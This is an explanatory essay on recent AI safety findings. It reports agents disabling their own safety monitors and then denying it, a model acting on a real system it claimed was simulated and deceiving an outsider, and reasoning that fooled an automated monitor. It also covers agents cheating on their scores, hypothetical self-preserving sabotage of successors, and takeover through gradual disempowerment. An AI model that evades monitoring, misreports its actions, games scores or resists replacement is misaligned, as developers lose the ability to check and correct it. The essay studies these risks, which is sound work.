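In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring during coding tasks. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that one suppressed security alerts and the other removed a safety monitor, then later wrongly denied doing so. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that other agents had launched software with monitoring switched off.

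OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why its AI agents disabled their own monitoring. The cause might be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much eagerness to finish the job, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company is testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Two cases can't show whether the agents were overeager or scheming, because both kinds of agent can take the same action, and the developer loses a check on its system either way.

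Anthropic's September assessment of its four incidents examines their causes in more depth. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises where the models were told they had no internet access when they did. In the three cases it examined closely, Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, with the models interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong signs that they were real. When investigators replayed the episode with clearer signs, it usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better, becoming much less likely to proceed when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

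In these four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 did try to deceive an outsider in a separate British test in July.

Anthropic wanted to publish its July report quickly, and this affected its conclusions. It took the models' stated beliefs largely at face value and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company thought those claims had been too strong. It also found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems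 without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

It is also uncertain how far good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI refusing to use unethical means to reach its goal, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work. Examples of plain refusal cut misbehaviour on similar tests from 22% to 15%, and examples in which the AI also explained its values cut it to about 3%. But training on cases so close to the test did little to improve the models' behaviour in separate audits. Training on conversations about users' dilemmas, which looked much less like the test, reduced misbehaviour on it just as well and improved behaviour more in the audits.

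Lindsey is less hopeful and writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both views can be right if good generalisation is possible but takes patient experimentation. A racing developer has a reason to stop as soon as it finds training examples that make the model pass the test.

What models read about AI matters as well. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. One scenario asked a model to design its successor, and the misaligned option was to make that successor secretly loyal to the model's own values. These are the shares of misaligned choices on questions drawn from articles and similar sources:

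| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving badly | 51% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving well | 9% |

The harm from bad examples was less robust than the benefit from good ones. On questions taken from textbooks, the extra stories of misbehaviour made no difference, while the good examples cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones and chose between written options, so the results may not predict what a capable agent would do. Still, a system that writes or selects training text has some influence over how its successor behaves, including how that successor would treat the system after it.

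None of these findings shows a system seeking a decisive lead. The agents in the incidents pursued their assigned tasks too hard and with too little care for others. The closest case may be the Hugging Face break-in. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences, he argues, were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He says he has no quantitative model for that estimate.

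A reckless AI system could still damage later generations. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude agents look for ways to fix faults in other models, and found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work. An agent that pursues only a good score can pass a flawed fix on to its successor, even if it has no long-term plans.

### Using AI to speed up safety work

The same agents are the best evidence that automated research could also make AI safer. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a central role to "AI for AI safety", the use of AI labour to improve the world's ability to handle more capable AI. Much of that labour would go into making the next generation safe. It would also relieve a shortage of researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising directions for alignment research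 than people to pursue them.

In the August study, Claude worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. It closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's score and a perfect score. On deception it closed 85%, while methods from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours Claude because the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

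A further trial more closely resembled a developer using its AI to work on a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, few enough for a person to read.

These fixes were tested on benchmarks, which limits what the results prove. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes such work as comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks can measure success. When people have to judge the answer instead, they can miss an automated researcher's errors. Determining whether a model hides its real aims is one of these harder problems. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements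 would last through extensive further training.

When new generations of AI arrive faster, safety research must also speed up to do as much for each one. Suppose a developer used to spend 90 days on safety research for each generation, and new generations now arrive every 30 days. The research must now go three times as fast. If AI makes two thirds of the work ten times faster but the remaining third still needs human judgement, the research speeds up only 2.5-fold and takes 36 days, six more than the developer has.

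Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, thinks the first such systems needn't be perfect. An AI with slightly wrong long-term aims could do terrible damage if it were free to pursue them without limit. But he wants AIs that follow instructions and turn down chances to seize power, and he thinks an AI with quite strange motives can still do that. On this view, the probability in the generation arithmetic is the chance that an AI passes its refusal to go rogue on to its successor, which may be higher than the chance that it passes on its exact values. Carlsmith admits that relying on such a refusal in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, and he wants to use the early systems to move quickly to something better.

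A misaligned system might help people slow down. If it fears its successors, as Salib argues it should, it has a reason to point out flaws in the next model or support a longer testing period. The delay would give people more time for safety work and postpone the system's replacement. But a racing developer is likely to treat such warnings as a fault and train the system to stop giving them. The system might then turn to secret sabotage, which would also undermine safety research if developers couldn't tell which results to trust.

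A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes could secure the extra time without the system's help. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also backed such a wait in December, according to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. With a minimum wait of 75 days between generations, a developer could make about five a year. If each generation had a 95% chance of preserving the intended aims, those aims would have about a 60% chance of surviving two years, compared with 29% at 12 generations a year.

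### Losing influence through ordinary competition

People could also lose control even if no AI system seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which companies hand decisions to AI because it decides faster and better. Companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind, as does an AI developer that insists on checking every step.

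They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, workers' pay accounts for about 60% of national output, and consumer spending for about 70%. If AI does most of the work, workers receive less money, their spending has less effect on what companies produce, and their strikes are less effective. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies can also spend those profits on lobbying against rules that would protect human jobs.

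People might be richer than today and still have little say in what the economy is for. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

The slow route doesn't require a decisive lead, or even a misaligned system, so aligning each AI with its owner wouldn't prevent it. It does depend on AI replacing people in nearly every kind of work, and on voters failing to tax and share the proceeds while they still have the power to do so. METR found that people still direct the research at Anthropic. But the pressure to hand the future to AI would remain even if alignment succeeded. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that many people oppose doing so but are coming to see how strongly events would push towards it once superintelligence exists.

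The two routes could combine. If companies and armies had already let AI run their daily operations, a misaligned system would have more within its reach and would depend less on people to keep its computers running. This would make it more likely to succeed and give it more reason to try.
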